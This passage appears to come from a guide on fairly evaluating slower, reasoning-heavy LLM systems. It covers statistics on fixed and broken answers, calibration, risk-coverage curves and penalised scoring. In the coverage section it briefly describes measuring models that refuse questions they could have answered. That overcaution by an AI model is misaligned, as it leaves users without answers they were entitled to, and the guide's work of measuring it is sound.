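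A builder can make this comparison with little computation. Mirzaei generated 16 solutions to each question, repeatedly drew smaller groups from them, and recorded each group's majority answer and total tokens. This gives the accuracy and token use of voting with any number of solutions up to 16. The token count should include critiques and checks that users never see, and ideally the text the model reads. To pick the best of eight solutions, the model has to reread them all, so it read at least 1.25 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with at most 0.37 for voting.

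A fair comparison must match the number of reasoning tokens as well as the number of answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts beat repeated revision when both produced the same number of solutions. But revision used fewer reasoning tokens, because the models reasoned much less when they were shown an earlier solution.

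Voting is not always the best use of a fixed number of tokens. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for competitive programming scored about 0.49 by refining its solutions and 0.45 by generating them in parallel, with 160,000 tokens each. The token budget also affects which system does better. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model got 56% right when it reasoned within a limit of 512 tokens, 31 percentage points less than when it answered directly within 256 tokens. A builder should therefore compare the systems on the real task and at several token budgets.

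### Answers fixed and answers broken

Suppose that a slower system answers 1,000 questions, fixing 40 of the quick system's wrong answers and breaking 28 of its right ones. Accuracy rises by 1.2 points. If $F$ is the number fixed, $B$ the number broken and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{F + B - \frac{(F-B)^2}{n}}$$

which is about 0.8 points here. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.8, so the test doesn't settle whether the slower system is better. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, 68 changes would split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time.

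The same net gain can be much stronger or weaker evidence:

| Fixed | Broken | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| 40 | 28 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | −0.4 to 2.8 |
| 160 | 148 | 1.2 points | 1.8 | −2.2 to 4.6 |

Both systems need to answer the same questions. If they answered different sets and were right about 80% of the time, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.8 points, even in the first two cases. If the slower system fixes 40 answers and breaks 28 per 1,000 questions, a builder would need about 3,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the true gain of 1.2 points.

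Some answers would change anyway because sampling is random, and running the quick system twice shows how many. If the second run fixes 30 answers and breaks 30, most of the 68 changes probably have nothing to do with slower reasoning. The formula accounts for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for variation between runs, so it is worth running both systems several times.

Counting the questions on which each system scores higher can be misleading when answers earn partial credit. Wang and colleagues compared AERA, the stopping controller described earlier, with generating a fixed 128 responses. AERA scored higher on 58 questions and lower on 15, but its average score was 0.41 points lower, so its average loss must have been much larger than its average gain.

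Published margins of error also need checking. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for the small late decline in their overthinking experiment. No possible result falls within that interval, because accuracy on their 60 problems can only change in steps of 1.7 points.

Testing many variants makes it likely that at least one will look better by chance. In one of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, a single answer seemed to beat the voting baseline by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. If there were no real differences, about two of the 36 intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The result was no longer significant after a correction for the seven methods tested in that setting.

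### Thresholds and real questions

A builder who tries ten thresholds and reports the best one will usually overstate the gain. To avoid this, the builder can choose the threshold on one set of questions and report how that same threshold does on another. When Wang and colleagues did this with AERA, it beat the fixed 128 responses by 0.65 points on the questions used to choose the threshold, but lost by 0.41 points on new questions. The difference between the two results could be chance, but only the result on new questions is a fair estimate.

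A threshold may also fail on questions unlike those it was fitted on. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) fitted a rule for withholding doubtful answers on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions. With a required confidence of 75%, the rule did worse than a prompt that only told the model to answer or abstain.

The final test should use questions from real users. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested tools that look for medical hazards in patients' messages. Hazards appeared in 66% of 41 scripted messages but only 8% of 2,000 real ones. If a tool caught 80% of hazards and correctly cleared 80% of harmless messages, 89% of its alerts would be right on the scripted messages, but only 26% on the real ones. An uncertainty trigger has the same problem if the test questions are harder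 than the ones users ask, because more of its flags will fall on right answers in real use than in the test.

The system needs a new test after each model update, because an update can change both the model's accuracy and what its confidence scores mean. If the old model stated 80% confidence in doubtful answers and the new one states 95%, a trigger that fires below 85% will stop firing on those answers, without any error message. Mirzaei saw a similar failure in Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried. A builder can catch this by logging how often the trigger fires.

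### Two tests for the confidence score

Calibration and discrimination need separate tests, because a score can pass one and fail the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, and two scores rate them as follows:

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 99% | 90% | 0.37 | 1 |

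Score A is useless as a trigger because it is the same for every answer. Score B would be a perfect trigger with a threshold of 95%, but readers would see wrong answers marked as 90% certain. Recalibrating on questions with known answers can correct Score B's percentages, but it can't make Score A distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

This distinction also shows whether a poor trigger needs a new threshold or a new score. Basu and colleagues tested two settings of one controller, which caught 93% and 2% of the hazards. Both had an AUROC of only 0.56, so they were equally poor at telling hazards from harmless messages and differed in their threshold. No threshold could have made either setting good at both catching hazards and clearing harmless messages.

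### Accuracy against the share answered

If a system may decline to answer, its accuracy depends on how often it does so. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions answered. To draw one, a builder sorts the answers from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

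In this invented example, each system answers 100 questions:

| Share answered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the quick system | 96% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the slow system | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% |

The slow system is better if it has to answer every question, but the quick one is much better if it can pass half of them to a person. Ordinary accuracy is only the last column, where the system answers everything. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that most models had similar accuracy on two scientific tests, but their risk-coverage curves differed.

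Two systems should be compared at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), since a system can make fewer errors just by refusing more questions. *I-CALM* (2026) checks for this by asking the model for its best guess after each refusal. If most of those guesses are right, the model is withholding answers users could have used.

### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Another approach is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −$L$ for a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. If the two systems in the last example answer only the groups of 25 questions that clear this bar, their total scores are:

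| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick system | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Slow system | 74 | 48 | 6 |

The best system therefore depends on the cost of a mistake, which the builder should decide before seeing the results.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reverse the apparent value of extra reasoning. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 questions, extra reasoning turns 100 replies of "I don't know" into 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average score falls by 0.04. This is a realistic risk, since Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning led some models to answer questions they had previously declined.

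Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, applied such scoring to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. When scored on accuracy alone, with no penalty, the two models benefited about equally from more reasoning. With a penalty of 1, and a rule that withheld answers below a confidence threshold of 0.95, both scored much higher than when they answered every question, and R1 scored well above s1 at larger budgets.

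Accuracy on the answered questions sometimes fell as the budget grew, partly because the models became confident enough to answer more questions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they were overthinking. The test also had only 30 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points when the model answers them all.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with newer models on 4,326 factual questions. The slower system answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. Accuracy also fell and the score rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues did not give the systems equal compute, so a method that uses less compute than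 answering twice might do as well.

They also recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. The four commercial models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored worse than a system that never answers. Moon found almost no adjustment in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but with that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% hardly changed it. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't prove that a model is adjusting to the risk of a wrong answer.

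### The decisions people make

If people use the answers to make decisions, the test should measure those decisions. The builder can assign people at random to the quick system, the slow system or no AI, give them the same questions, and record their final answers and the time they took. Ratings can be a useful addition, but they can't replace measuring the decisions.

Results should be reported separately for right and wrong AI answers, because experiments often include far more AI errors than real use does. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, where half the AI's answers were wrong, people without AI did best. If the results are reweighted for an AI that is right nine times in ten, people make the right decision about 86% of the time with first-person hedges, 83% with plain AI answers and 77% without AI. This assumes that people would treat each answer the same way if the AI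 made fewer mistakes, but it shows that the share of AI errors can change which group does best.

The margin of error also has to allow for each person making several decisions. If 200 people make eight decisions each, and the correlation between any two results from the same person is 0.1, the 1,600 decisions contain about as much information as 940 independent ones.

### Signs of a false success

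Higher ratings with equal accuracy are the clearest warning that the slower system may only seem better, since a pause or a streamed display can raise ratings. To test whether the reasoning helped, the builder should show raters both systems' answers at the same speed, without saying which system wrote them.

If voters prefer the slower system's answers and those answers are also longer, the length may explain the preference, since length alone can make people more confident in an answer. The builder can repeat the vote with explanations of equal length, or check the final answers against known results.

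A gain that comes only from easy questions is also suspect. If a slow system improves from 95% to 97% on 900 easy questions and stays at 30% on 100 hard ones, its overall accuracy rises by 1.8 points without any improvement where it was most needed. Such gains can also require much more computation. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that combining 15 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 98.0% to 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens.

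The builder should therefore break down results by difficulty, but mustn't define "hard" as the questions the quick system got wrong in the same test. Suppose the quick system has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will get about 200 wrong, and if it tries those again, it will get about 160 right. A slower system could show the same apparent improvement without being any better. Separate earlier runs of the quick system give a fairer measure of difficulty.
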